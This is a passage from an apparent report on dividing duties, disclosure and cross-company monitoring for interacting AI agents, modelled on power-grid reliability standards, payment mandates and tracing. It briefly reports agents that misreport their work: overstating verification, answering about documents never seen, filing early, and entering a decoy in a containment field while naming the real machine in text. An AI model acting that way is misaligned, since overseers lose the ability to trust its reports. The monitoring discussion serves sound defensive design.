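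| Notify the payment provider of a suspended order | Marketplace and payment provider | **Nobody** | The marketplace informs only the buyer and the seller |
| Preserve the messages and the accepted terms | Chain and manufacturer | Marketplace | All the messages pass through it |

The first gap matters if the lorry breaks down. Every company's record would look normal, and the chain would learn of the problem only when its shops had no cups. The manufacturer is the natural owner of this duty, because it hires the haulier and would hear of a delay first. The second gap could be expensive, because the marketplace might suspend an order for suspected fraud and the payment provider, unaware of the suspension, would still pay. The marketplace should own this duty, because it knows of the suspension first.

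The parties also have to decide what happens if the marketplace wants to release an order but the payment provider still suspects fraud. They might let the payment provider decide and hold the money until it does, because a late payment is easier to fix than a payment to a fraudster.

### Sender, receiver, platform or coordinator

The marketplace owns four of the eight duties in the table. That is convenient, but it will not suit every exchange.

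The sender of a claim usually knows most about it. The manufacturer, for example, can easily check its own production schedule. However, a sender may have reasons to mislead, like the merchant's agent that had 40 tents in stock and would not say so. A sender also may not know how the receiver will use the claim. The manufacturer's agent gave a correct date for what it understood by "delivery", but did not know that a promotion depended on it.

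Making the receiver responsible for checking a claim makes some sense, because it suffers if the claim is false and so has a motive to check. But it often lacks the means. The café chain, for example, cannot look inside the factory's systems. The Salesforce runs also give little reason to rely on the receiver's agent to go back to a source. Receivers are better suited to own checks that need only their own information, such as whether an order fits the budget.

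A platform sees both sides of a deal and can build a check into the procedure, such as reserving sold items, which the *BazaarBench* market did not do. But many platforms earn money from completed deals, and the completion rate in *BazaarBench* hardly fell when sellers cheated more, so a platform may have little financial reason to add such a check.

A neutral coordinator has no stake in any deal and could watch several platforms at once, but somebody has to pay for it and the operators have to accept its instructions. A coordinator may be worthwhile where many companies depend on each other every day, as on the power grid, but it is hard to justify for occasional orders of paper cups.

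A sensible default is to give each duty to the party that can see the problem, can act on it and does not profit from ignoring it. If no party meets all three conditions, the operators can split the duty into parts that each have a suitable owner. For the delivery date, the manufacturer could be responsible for stating when the cups will reach the shops, and the marketplace for blocking any order without that statement.

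### Shared duties and powerless owners

An important duty may go undone if everyone is responsible for it. If a marketplace requires all its members to report suspicious agents, for example, each member can assume that another has already reported, and after a failure each can blame the others. Sharing a duty this way can also create false confidence, as it did for the two agents in *Agents of Chaos* that treated each other's agreement as confirmation.

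Many NERC requirements bind a whole class of companies, but the duties do not overlap because each company is responsible for its own area or equipment. Under IRO-014, the coordinator that identifies an emergency in its own area has to notify the others itself. A marketplace could copy this by requiring each member to report what its own agent encounters.

An owner may also lack the authority to do its job. The Salesforce security agent was responsible for assessing the release but could not stop it. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that in 2003 MISO, the reliability coordinator for FirstEnergy's area, had much weaker authority than some of its counterparts. IRO-001 addresses this problem by requiring the coordinator to act and other companies to comply. For software, a technical lock may work better than a promise to comply. If the release system will not run without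 the security team's approval, the release agent cannot ignore a refusal.

### Parties outside the register

Even a complete assignment of duties binds only the parties it names. Large data centres show what can happen when an important group is left out. Their protective equipment disconnects them from the grid and switches them to backup power when the voltage strays too far from normal. *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* (Behr, 2026) reports that dozens of data centres did this at once after a 2024 transmission outage in Virginia, and grid operators suddenly lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand. The grid kept running, but NERC warned that the same incident among a cluster of much larger data centres could cause cascading shutdowns.

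The companies behind these data centres had no duties under NERC's standards, because NERC had no role for them on its register. The Federal Power Act already gives FERC jurisdiction over all "users, owners and operators" of the bulk power system, as the National Law Review points out, but regulators had not used that jurisdiction to put duties directly on a class of electricity consumers.

Until such a role existed, NERC had to work through other organisations. In spring 2026 it issued an alert with compulsory responses, but Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains that the alert applied to organisations already on the register. They had to study the effect of data centres on the grid and list the technical data they needed. The data centres had no duty under NERC's standards to supply it.

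Voluntary cooperation did not close the gap either. In March a data centre trade group told Behr that closer cooperation since the earlier incidents had helped to prevent new ones. On 22 July the grid's protection normally cleared a fault on a power line in Virginia. Demand across PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and other Mid-Atlantic states, fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026). Howland (2026) reports in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* that this was the largest such event in PJM's history. PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, against a permitted thirty, and found no significant effect on reliability, but the loss was about two and a half times that of 2024.

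By then NERC was already writing rules for the missing group. Its first proposal would have created one new role, with a threshold of 20 megawatts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026). On 16 July, six days before the Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to file standards and registration rules by the end of the year. In August, NERC (2026) replaced the single role with two, an owner and an operator of "computational load", which can be different companies. It also raised the threshold to 50 megawatts, for sites connected at 100 kilovolts or more.

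Meier (2026) summarises the August drafts in *NERC Computational Load Update*. The owner would supply data on how its equipment behaves during a disturbance and record when its circuit breakers open. The company running the site would maintain a line of communication with the grid's control rooms. The drafts also borrow from IRO-001, so data centres would have to comply with operating instructions.

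The standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*), and NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The rules cannot bind data centres in the United States until FERC approves them. Texas's regulator adopted state rules in July without waiting for the federal ones (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*).

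FERC's approval would not settle who must prevent another event like the one in July. The August drafts did not specify how large a voltage disturbance a data centre must withstand without disconnecting. Operating instructions cannot replace that requirement, because the equipment disconnects before anyone in a control room could call. NERC's working group is preparing the requirement separately, and NERC must give FERC a plan for the next set of standards by 1 March 2027.

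A threshold for each site also misses the part of the risk that comes from many sites reacting in the same way at once. A register that listed only the largest agent operators would miss the same kind of risk if hundreds of small ones ran the same model. Some parties will stay outside any register. A marketplace can refuse agents from companies that have not accepted its rules, but a retailer with a public web form may not know that an agent is filling it in. That retailer can assign duties only to itself, so it has to make every check on its own or limit what the form can do.

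## Agreeing what must cross the boundary

A duty owner often needs information that only the other side has. On 8 September 2011, a high-voltage line in Arizona went out of service, and within eleven minutes cascading outages had cut off about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, Southern California and Baja California. Under the N-1 criterion, the grid should have withstood the loss of that one line. But some of the line's power shifted onto the smaller network of the Imperial Irrigation District, a Californian utility, and overloaded two of its transformers.

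Those transformers had an emergency rating, the load they could carry for a short time, of 110% of their normal rating. The utility had set its protective relays, which disconnect equipment before it is damaged, to act at 127% of the normal rating. That left its staff almost no time to respond, and both transformers disconnected within 40 seconds.

The utility had not told its neighbours about the 127% setting. The companies exchanged planning studies each season, but each study typically had good data only for its author's own area and used default values for everything else. Had the neighbours known about the setting, they could have planned for the transformers to disconnect early. Investigators recommended that grid operators share such settings and flag any below 150% of the normal rating or 115% of the emergency rating, whichever is greater. For these transformers, 115% of the emergency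 rating is 126.5% of the normal rating, so the 150% threshold applied and the 127% setting was well below it.

### A limit that one side says it disclosed

On 4 November 2006 the German grid operator E.ON Netz switched off a double line over the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass underneath. More current then flowed through other lines, including one that connected E.ON Netz's area to that of its neighbour, RWE TSO. According to the *Final Report* of the investigation by UCTE, the association of continental Europe's transmission grid operators, the companies had different relay settings at their ends of this line. Both put the line's capacity at 2,000 amperes, but E.ON Netz's relays would disconnect it at 3,000 amperes and RWE's at 2,100. E.ON Netz's rules let staff accept up to 2,550 amperes for an hour, so a current they considered tolerable could disconnect the line at RWE's end.

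At 22:10 E.ON Netz's staff hurriedly changed the connections in a substation, expecting the current on a line to fall by about 80 amperes, but it rose by 67. RWE's relays disconnected the line two seconds later, and after another 15 seconds the European grid had split into three parts. More than 15 million households lost power.

E.ON Netz said that its staff had not been aware of RWE's settings. RWE said that it had sent them, most recently in September 2003, and had repeated them by telephone that evening. UCTE recorded both accounts but did not audit them. UCTE's *Interim Report* (2006) had already called the difference critical because the line was so heavily loaded. E.ON Netz also had not calculated whether its grid would still meet the N-1 criterion, and it told its neighbours only at 19:00 that it would switch off the line that evening instead of after midnight.

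If RWE's account is right, the limit had crossed the boundary twice without affecting the decision. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw a similar failure among agents, where a fact could appear in a message but never reach the matching field in either side's records. A disclosure agreement therefore has to specify both who sends the information and where it must end up.

### What grid operators now have to tell each other

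European Union rules now explicitly require neighbouring grid operators to agree the relay settings for the lines that join their areas before the equipment enters service, and to coordinate before changing them. Operators must also report any changes without delay.

The North American standards leave more of the decision to the company that needs the information. NERC's *Reliability Coordinator Data and information Specification and Collection* (IRO-010) requires each reliability coordinator to keep a written specification of the information it needs to plan, monitor and assess its area. The specification also covers deadlines, formats, security and a way to resolve conflicting data. The coordinator sends it to the companies concerned, which must supply what it lists. NERC's *Transmission Operator and Balancing Authority Data and Information Specification and Collection* (TOP-003) is the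 equivalent for companies that run transmission lines or balance supply and demand. FERC (2023) described amendments that would make each specification identify the company it applies to, so that a named company is responsible for every item.

Under the North American approach, a company can ask for whatever its own studies require, but it may not know what to ask for. The Imperial Irrigation District's neighbours would have learned of the 127% setting only if somebody had thought to request it. A fixed list avoids that problem, but it covers only the dangers its writers foresaw. Agent operators could combine a short list that everyone must disclose with a right to ask for more.

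For spoken instructions, NERC's standard COM-002 also requires the receiver to repeat the instruction, not necessarily word for word, and the sender to confirm that the repetition is correct. The sender must give the instruction again if the repetition is wrong, and try something else if no answer comes. NERC defines an operating instruction as a command, which excludes a discussion of possible actions. Operators in two control rooms can therefore discuss opening a switch without either of them treating the discussion as an order. Agents need an equally clear distinction between discussing a price and making a binding offer.

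Repeating a message back catches a misheard number more reliably than it catches a difference in meaning. In the cup order, a useful repetition would have described the result: the cups leave the factory on 1 June and reach the shops on 5 June. The chain's agent could then have compared 5 June with the start of the promotion.

### Why a shared format is not enough

A message format can require a date without making clear what has to happen by then, as the cup order showed. "Authorised" is even less clear. It may mean that an agent has permission to log in, that it may place orders in general, that its principal has approved this particular order, or that a bank has reserved the money. An agent that receives "authorised: yes" can easily act on the wrong meaning.

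Traders solved part of this problem long before agents existed, using Incoterms, a set of standard delivery terms with three-letter codes published by the International Chamber of Commerce. Under EXW ("ex works"), the seller delivers by making the goods available at its own premises. Under DAP ("delivered at place"), the seller delivers when the goods arrive at a named destination, ready for unloading. If the order form had required an Incoterms code and a place, the two companies would have had to choose between the factory and the shops. Most words that agents exchange have no such code, so operators have to write their own definitions and number the versions, starting with the words that trigger a payment or a deadline.

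For the cup order, a specification in the style of IRO-010 could look like this:

| Item | What the café chain's agent states | What the manufacturer's agent states |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and principal | It acts for the chain, and a software supplier runs it | It acts for the manufacturer, which also runs it |
| Scope and expiry of authority | It may order cups at the proposed price until 17:00 today | It may accept rush orders until Friday |
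| Meaning of key terms | "Delivery" means arrival at the shops | It accepts that meaning and gives the dispatch date separately |
| Limits at which it will stop | It cancels if the cups have not left the factory by 28 May | Its quote lapses after two hours |
| Source of claims | The shops' stock count from that morning | The production schedule, with the time it was last updated |

The fourth row corresponds to the relay settings. An agent that withdraws without warning can leave the other side with a half-completed deal, just as a relay can leave a neighbour with an unexpected load. Stating a response time would also help with a failure in the Salesforce experiments, in which lead agents filed their results before other agents had replied. Shekkizhar and colleagues note that current A2A software cannot tell a pending request from a deadlock. If the specialist had stated that it needed 20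 minutes, the lead would have had a reason to wait that long and no longer.

The last row matters because agents lose track of where a claim came from as they pass it on. In one run, a lead agent accepted website text that another agent had quoted, and filed its answer with the remark "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions". The lead had seen only one agent's account of those outlets. A record of where and when each piece of text was obtained would have let the lead check one of the sources itself. Agents can also be wrong about who has the source. Some asked others to analyse documents that were on the requesting agent's machine. Some recipients pointed this out, but others answered from assumptions without mentioning that they had never seen the documents.

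### A spending limit that changes during a negotiation

An agent's authority may change between the time it starts a task and the time it commits. When the Salesforce agents delegated part of a task, they frequently dropped, narrowed or widened the principal's conditions, such as price ceilings and approval requirements. Reid and colleagues give a procurement example in which a limit falls from $20,000 to $10,000 and the change never reaches the negotiating agent.

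Suppose the café chain's finance office gives the purchasing agent a signed credential on Monday, valid for a week, to spend up to $20,000. On Wednesday the office cuts the limit to $10,000 in its own records, but the agent keeps negotiating with the $20,000 limit. On Thursday it accepts an offer of $16,000. The manufacturer checks the credential, finds that the signature is genuine and the credential has not expired, and starts making cups. The chain now has an order $6,000 over its new limit.

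The most direct remedy is to check the agent's authority again just before the acceptance becomes binding. The marketplace queries the chain's authorisation service, which looks up Wednesday's limit and refuses to authorise the $16,000. This works only if the finance office enters new limits in the system that the service reads. Operators that cannot run a live check for every deal could issue credentials that expire quickly. If each credential lasts an hour and every renewal uses the current limit, an agent can act on an old limit for at most an hour.

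Another possible check is matched confirmation, in which each side submits the terms separately and the deal takes effect only if the two submissions match. On its own, this would have missed the problem, because both agents would have submitted $16,000. It would have caught the problem if the chain's copy had to come from its finance system, which had the new limit. Matched confirmation is more useful for the delivery date, provided the form defines that term. It also has to compare the fields that take effect, not just the accompanying text. In one Salesforce scenario, an agent named the compromised computer in its written account but entered a decoy in the field for containing the attack.

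A cooling-off period would give the chain, say, a day to cancel without penalty. Somebody in the finance office could stop the $16,000 order if they noticed it in time. But with a rush order, the manufacturer would have to either wait a day or risk making cups that nobody would pay for. A buyer could also use the period to keep looking for a better price. A cooling-off period makes most sense for large orders that are not urgent.

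The fresh check is the best choice for this failure because it reads the record that changed. The chain should be responsible for keeping its limit current, and the marketplace for asking for it. Neither duty would have prevented the original mistake about the delivery date, which didn't involve authority, so an operator needs at least one check on what an agent may do and another on what the two sides have agreed.

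### Identity schemes and payment mandates

Parts of this exchange can run on existing technology. OAuth, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, lets one service issue a token that gives software limited access to another. The token can identify the principal and the agent acting for it, what the agent may do, and when the permission expires. The receiver can ask the issuer whether the token is still active, which is a simple form of the fresh check. However, permissions are often short labels such as "place orders", so two companies would still have to agree on how to express a $10,000 limit and how to update it.

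Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, has agents sign their web requests so that merchants can distinguish approved shopping agents from other automated visitors. This only partly helps the retailer that does not know who is filling in its web form, because an unsigned request could still come from a person or from an agent outside the scheme.

Payment mandates go further and record what the principal approved. Google introduced the best-known version in September 2025 as part of its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). A mandate is a digitally signed statement that the other parties can check. If the shopper is present, they sign a cart mandate that fixes the items and the price. If the agent will buy something later on its own, the shopper signs an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry time. A separate payment mandate tells the bank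 and the card network that an agent took part. In a dispute, the merchant and the shopper can both use what the shopper signed to show whether the purchase was within its terms.

A signature proves that somebody approved the terms at a certain time. In the procurement example, an intent mandate signed on Monday for $20,000 would still have looked valid on Thursday unless the chain had revoked it and the manufacturer had checked for revocation. Signing a mandate for "delivery by 1 June" would also have left that phrase ambiguous. Mandates therefore work best alongside a fresh check and agreed definitions.

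Official standards are at an earlier stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. That month, its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents and control what they may do. The uses it proposed were mostly within a single enterprise, which can issue all the credentials itself. When agents from different companies interact, each company also has to decide whose credentials to trust.

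### What disclosure costs

Grid operators lose little by telling a neighbour when a relay will act, but an agent may lose money by revealing its limit. Suppose the chain would pay up to $10,000 for the cups and the manufacturer would accept $7,000. Any price in between benefits both, and splitting the difference gives $8,500. If the manufacturer learns of the $10,000 limit, it can refuse anything under $9,900, and the chain may give in and pay $1,400 more. The seller's agent that disclosed its $350,000 reservation price in a lease negotiation exposed its principal to a similar risk, because the other side could then hold out for a price close to that minimum.

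Limits can be sensitive for other reasons. If a payment provider announces that it reviews every order above $5,000, a fraudster will place several orders for $4,900. Information that one company shares for a single deal may also later reach a competitor through the agent that received it.

Operators should therefore separate the limits that affect safety or timing from those that affect only the price. The manufacturer needs to know that the chain will cancel if the cups have not left by 28 May, because it could otherwise make cups for a cancelled order. It does not need to know the most the chain would pay. The chain's spending authority is harder to classify, because the manufacturer needs to know that the chain's agent may commit $8,500 but could exploit knowledge of the full $10,000 limit.

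The marketplace can solve this by checking the limit privately and telling the manufacturer only that the order is within it. This takes few resources and is easy to understand, but the chain has to trust the marketplace, which may earn more from a higher price.

### Proving one fact without revealing the rest

Cryptography can reduce the need for that trust. The simplest method is selective disclosure. The finance office combines each fact about the agent, such as its principal, role or expiry date, with a random number and puts them through a hash function, which produces a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. The office then signs the list of codes. To prove its expiry date, the agent reveals only that date and the random number used with it. The manufacturer recomputes the code and checks that it is on the signed list, while the other facts remain hidden.

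This is not enough for a spending limit, because the agent would have to reveal the limit itself. A zero-knowledge range proof can show that the limit is at least as high as the price without revealing it. One way to build such a proof has four steps:

1. The finance office takes the limit *L* and a random number *r* and computes a commitment, *C* = *g*<sup>*L*</sup>*h*<sup>*r*</sup>. The values *g* and *h* are public and belong to a mathematical group chosen so that *C* hides *L*, and so that nobody can feasibly open *C* to a different limit. The office signs *C* with an expiry time.
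2. When the parties reach a price *P*, both sides can compute *C*/*g*<sup>*P*</sup>, which equals *g*<sup>*L*−*P*</sup>*h*<sup>*r*</sup>. This is a commitment to the unspent part of the limit, *L* − *P*.
3. The agent makes a separate commitment to each binary digit of *L* − *P*. It proves that each digit is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the committed difference.
4. The manufacturer checks the proof. With 14 digits, it shows that the difference lies between 0 and 16,383. A negative difference cannot pass.

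If the limit is $10,000 and the price is $8,500, the difference is $1,500 and the proof succeeds. The manufacturer learns that the agent may pay $8,500, but not how much more it could have paid. If the price were $16,000, the agent could not produce a valid proof from the new limit. It could still produce one from Monday's commitment to $20,000 if that commitment had not expired or been revoked, so the manufacturer would have to check that the commitment was current.

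The manufacturer could also misuse the proofs by asking for them at one price after another. If it knows only that the limit is between $0 and $20,000, each answer can halve the range, and eight answers narrow it to less than $80. The chain's agent should therefore give a proof only for a price that both sides have already accepted.

A proof also cannot make the underlying record true. A merchant could prove that its signed stock record lists at least eight tents without revealing the total, but the buyer would still have to trust whoever counted the tents.

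## Monitoring across operators

An order can carry honest, up-to-date information and still contribute to a wider failure. Reid and colleagues describe shoppers' agents that compare substitute services, such as energy contracts. One retailer cuts its price slightly, and many agents switch to it at once. The retailer raises its price to cope with the demand, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest retailer, which then raises its price too. Each switch looks sensible in the records of the operator whose agent made it. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) make the general point in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that a system can fail to behave well even when its parts do.

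The harm in the energy example is visible only in the total, and the fault in the cup order was found only when somebody compared two logs. A fault can also make every operator's agents slightly less reliable, by too little for any one operator to distinguish from chance. To catch all of these, a monitor needs both sides' records of a handoff, totals across many operators and a baseline for normal behavior. It also needs a way to detect when its own information is out of date. In 2003 the computer model used by MISO, the reliability coordinator for FirstEnergy's area, lacked the current state of a line outside MISO's own area. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) reports that most agent systems enter production only partly integrated and that faults in how the parts fit together outnumber errors in individual tasks, which is another reason to look beyond single tasks.

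### How grid operators built a wider view

A control room receives meter readings every few seconds, and some of them are missing or wrong. State estimation combines them into one consistent picture of the grid:

1. The software starts with the readings and a model of the network, including which switches are open.
2. It assumes a voltage at every point and calculates what each meter should then read.
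3. It adjusts the voltages to minimise the sum of (*z* − *h*)²/*σ*² over all the meters, where *z* is a meter's reading, *h* is the calculated value and *σ* is the meter's typical error. Accurate meters therefore count for more.
4. It flags readings that still fit badly, removes them and repeats the calculation.

Suppose one line brings power into a substation and two lines take it out. The meters read 100 megawatts in, and 60 and 45 out, but the power in must equal the power out. If the meters are equally accurate, the best estimate spreads the 5-megawatt discrepancy evenly across all three, giving 101.7 in, and 58.3 and 43.3 out. The three readings show that at least one meter is wrong, but not which one. To find it, the software needs more readings, for example from the far ends of the lines.

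The software then repeats the calculation with each important element removed in turn, to check whether the grid meets the N-1 criterion. On the day of the 2011 blackout, this check gave the Imperial Irrigation District 44 minutes' warning. It predicted that losing one of the district's two transformers would load the other to about 139% of its normal rating, enough for that transformer's relay to disconnect it. But the software showed the result only as a colour on a page that staff had to open, and the operator on duty did not open it.

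State estimation can also fail to find a solution, as it did at a neighbouring grid operator more than half an hour before the blackout. The operator told nobody. The reliability coordinator's software showed problems on that operator's system, but the coordinator did not pass them on because it did not know that the operator could no longer see them.

An operator cannot explain a problem that starts in a neighbour's system if its model covers only its own. The district could see only one or two substations into its neighbours' systems, and its software represented everything else as imaginary generators at the ends of the connecting lines. When the Arizona line failed, staff saw the load on their transformers climb without knowing why. Extending the model helps only if the added data are correct. Investigators found two models of the western grid in which the electrical impedance of the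 district's transformers differed by a factor of two, enough to change their calculated load by about 16%. NERC's standard IRO-002, *Reliability Coordination*, now requires the western coordinators to maintain a shared reference model from which each derives its own.

Readings from distant sites are also hard to compare if their clocks disagree. Phasor measurement units take up to 30 readings a second and stamp each with satellite time. Grid operators can then measure how far the alternating voltage at one site runs ahead of that at another. A growing difference in this phase angle is a sign of stress. On a 60-hertz grid, one degree corresponds to only 46 microseconds, so ordinary clocks are not accurate enough. Three of the companies affected in 2011 had these devices but had not integrated them into their control rooms well enough to use them that day. The data mainly helped investigators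 reconstruct the sequence of events afterwards.

IRO-002 requires each coordinator to monitor its neighbours' areas as well as its own. Its main control centre must have backup data-exchange equipment with separate routes. The coordinator must test the backup at least every 90 days and start fixing any failure within two hours. Control-room staff must have authority to approve planned outages of their monitoring tools, so that nobody else can switch the tools off for maintenance at a bad moment.

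Another standard, IRO-008, requires coordinators to ensure that somebody assesses the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes, and to notify affected companies if a limit is at risk. The 2011 cascade took 11 minutes, so a half-hourly assessment can prevent one like it only if it reveals the weakness before the first line fails.

Some of the newer duties concern the monitoring itself. IRO-018 requires coordinators to have a procedure for judging the quality of their live data and a separate process that alerts staff if the alarm software stops. NERC cited the investigations of the 2003 and 2011 blackouts when it proposed the standard. NERC (2021) also recommends a backup way to assess the grid, regular drills, and a set time for switching to the backup, such as 10 or 15 minutes after the main tools fail.

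### Following one request through two companies

A handoff between agents leaves a record on both sides, though no physical law makes the two records agree. If the café chain's log shows 40 orders sent and the manufacturer's shows 38 received, something went wrong in between. To identify the two missing orders, the companies need to use the same label for each order in both logs.

Software engineers already use such labels to follow a request through many services. W3C's *Trace Context* (2019), a specification from the main standards body for the web, defines a short text field that travels with a request and contains a 32-digit trace identifier for the whole request and a 16-digit identifier for the step that sent it. When the chain's agent asks for a quote, it creates both identifiers. When the manufacturer's agent queries its production schedule, it keeps the trace identifier but replaces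 the step identifier with one for its own step. Every log entry records the step and the step that caused it. Anyone with both agents' logs can search for the trace identifier and rebuild the order as a tree.

Orders that wait in a queue are harder to follow, because the software that takes an order out of the queue may start a new trace. AWS's guidance *AGENTSEC05-BP02 Implement distributed tracing for agent interactions* therefore recommends that the application attach a second identifier. It also helps to record more than the sequence of an agent's steps. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) describes a system in which the trace links each claim that a task is complete to the evidence for it and the result of the check. A single organisation governs that system and can require such records, whereas two companies would have to agree on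 them.

A trace identifier follows a single request, but a wrong fact can spread through many requests. Reid and colleagues recommend tagging each piece of data with its origin when it enters the system and keeping the tag through every handoff. If the manufacturer's production schedule were wrong one morning, its customers could use the tags to find every promise that relied on it, including any that their own agents had passed on. The method works less well when a language model summarises ten documents, because the summary has to inherit all ten tags even if the model used only one document. After a few handoffs, almost all the data may carry nearly every tag.

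### Signed log segments

Operators also need to be able to trust each other's logs. Reid and colleagues propose that each operator keep and cryptographically sign a log segment, the part of a shared record that covers its own agents' actions. Each entry can also include a hash of the previous entry, so that changing an entry later breaks the chain of hashes. A signature commits the operator to its account, but Reid and colleagues note that it does not prove that the action happened.

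*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) applies this to a request between two organisations whose agents run on different software frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen. The organisations share only the public keys needed to check each other's signatures. The receiving organisation checks the sender's identity, the software of its own agent and what the request is allowed to do, then writes the action to its signed log. Each entry contains a hash of the inputs rather than the inputs themselves, so an outsider can check the record without reading sensitive prompts.

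A signed log can pass verification even if it is incomplete, for example because software crashed before writing an entry. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment that introduced 28 omissions and false entries into a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log caught none of them, while a log kept outside the software caught all 28. At a boundary, the other company's part of the log can serve as the outside log, but only for messages that passed between the companies. If the manufacturer's agent never checked the production schedule, the combined log would not reveal it.

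### Where the tracing standards stand

The basic identifiers are fairly settled. The first version of Trace Context became a full W3C standard in 2020, although *NovaFabric* (2026) lists the second as still a candidate draft in July 2026. Model Context Protocol has a final convention for carrying the identifiers when an agent calls a tool. For A2A, Google's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* says both sides "should" pass them on, which in standards language is a recommendation. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an optional add-on that nests the second agent's trace inside the first's.

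Standard names for what agents do are less mature. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose tools many companies use to collect traces, still labels its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* as in development. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June so they could change independently, and had made no official release there by late August. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, finds that older standards do not fully capture some of what agents produce, such as generated claims, stored memories and messages to other agents.

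Two companies could therefore join their traces today if both chose to, but they would have to write some of the definitions themselves. Most of the published work is specifications, designs and tests under one organisation's control. Results from independent companies that used joined traces in ordinary business would be much stronger evidence, but they are hard to find.

### Who sees what

Operators can share what they record in several ways, and they give up different amounts of privacy in each.

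| Arrangement | Who sees what | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two operators exchange traces | Each sees the other's record of their shared handoffs | Records that disagree, such as the two meanings of "delivery" | Patterns across other companies |
| A platform monitors its own traffic | The platform sees every message that passes through it | One item promised to two buyers, or many agents switching at once | Activity inside each company or on other platforms |
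| A neutral monitor collects summaries | The monitor sees each operator's daily counts | Trends across platforms, and which operators they affect | The cause, until an operator supplies details |
| Operators pool statistics without raw data | Everyone sees only the total | A general rise in errors | Which operators the rise affects |

The last arrangement needs only simple arithmetic. Suppose three operators have 3, 2 and 4 errors to report. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one operator adds to its count and the other subtracts from its own. The first and second operators pick 17, the first and third pick 5, and the second and third pick 11. The first reports 3 + 17 + 5 = 25, the second reports 2 − 17 + 11 = −4, and the third reports 4 − 5 − 11 = −12. The reports add up to 9, the true total, because every secret number cancels. Real systems draw the numbers from a very large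 range, so that nobody can infer an operator's count from its report alone.

If one operator fails to report, however, its secret numbers no longer cancel, and the total is meaningless until the others supply the missing ones. A typing error can also distort the total, and no one can trace it. For most groups of companies, a trusted monitor that receives plain counts will be simpler and more useful. The masked version makes sense for direct competitors that would otherwise share nothing.

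These arrangements can also be combined. The café chain and the manufacturer could each keep full traces for their own use, send daily counts to a neutral monitor, and exchange the traces of particular orders when the monitor reports a rise in the counts.

### How pooling reveals a small rise

Suppose twenty operators agree on what counts as an odd event, such as a cancelled order or two records that disagree. Each operator averages 2 a day, and one day each has 3. If odd events happen independently and at a steady average rate, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. For one operator that is √2, or about 1.4, so a count of 3 is only 0.7 standard deviations above average. An operator would have 3 or more on about one day in three, so it would have no reason to investigate.

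Together the operators have 60 events where they expected 40. The standard deviation of the total is √40, or about 6.3, so 60 is 3.2 standard deviations above normal. Chance alone would produce 60 or more events on about one day in 500. When *n* similar operators all see the same rise, pooling their counts multiplies its size in standard deviations by √*n*, which is about 4.5 for twenty operators.

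This assumes that the operators' counts are independent. If many of them run the same model, a faulty update or an unusual kind of order may cause errors at all of them on the same day. If every pair of counts has a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the total rises from 40 to 40(1 + 19*ρ*). With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation grows to 10.8, so 60 events are only 1.9 standard deviations above normal. This falls to 1.0 with a correlation of 0.5, and to 0.7 if the counts always move together, in which case twenty operators are no better than one at telling an unusual day from a normal one.

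Operators should therefore set the alarm from how much the total has varied in the past, rather than from the Poisson formula alone, and count events separately for each model and version. Suppose another day's 60 events come from ten operators on one model with 4 each and ten on other models with 2 each. The first group has 40 events against an expected 20, which is 4.5 standard deviations above normal by the Poisson formula, while the second group has the expected 20. Even if the true significance is lower because the first group shares a model, the operators now know which model to investigate.

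Double counting also violates the assumption. If both companies report every failed handoff, the 40 expected reports describe only 20 separate failures. The standard deviation of the total is then 8.9, and 60 reports are 2.2 standard deviations above normal instead of 3.2. A monitor that receives trace identifiers with the reports can remove the duplicates. If it receives only masked totals, it cannot remove them, so the operators would have to agree in advance which side reports.

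The statistics do not include errors that nobody flags. If every operator uses the same model to look for odd events, all of them may miss the same kind. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that a monitoring agent has the same reliability limits as the agents it watches, while fixed rules cover fewer new kinds of failure. It treats building monitors that fail independently of the agents as an unsolved problem. Combining fixed rules with a monitoring agent that runs on a different model would at least make a shared blind spot less likely.

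### Objections to sharing

Companies will worry first about trade secrets, because a full trace can show prices, suppliers and the instructions given to an agent. But a monitor that counts errors needs none of these, and two trading partners already know the terms of their own deals. They could compare hashes of the terms and reveal the text only if the hashes differ. However, the hashes would still match if both sides used the same words to mean different things, as in the cup order.

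Privacy is a bigger problem when the principal is a shopper. A trace can contain a home address or a medical purchase, and a lasting identifier could connect one person's purchases at different shops. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends redacting traces, limiting how long companies keep them, or storing only a summary of where the information came from. Creating a new random identifier for each order would also prevent anyone from linking purchases by the identifier alone. However, redaction may delete the field that explains a failure.

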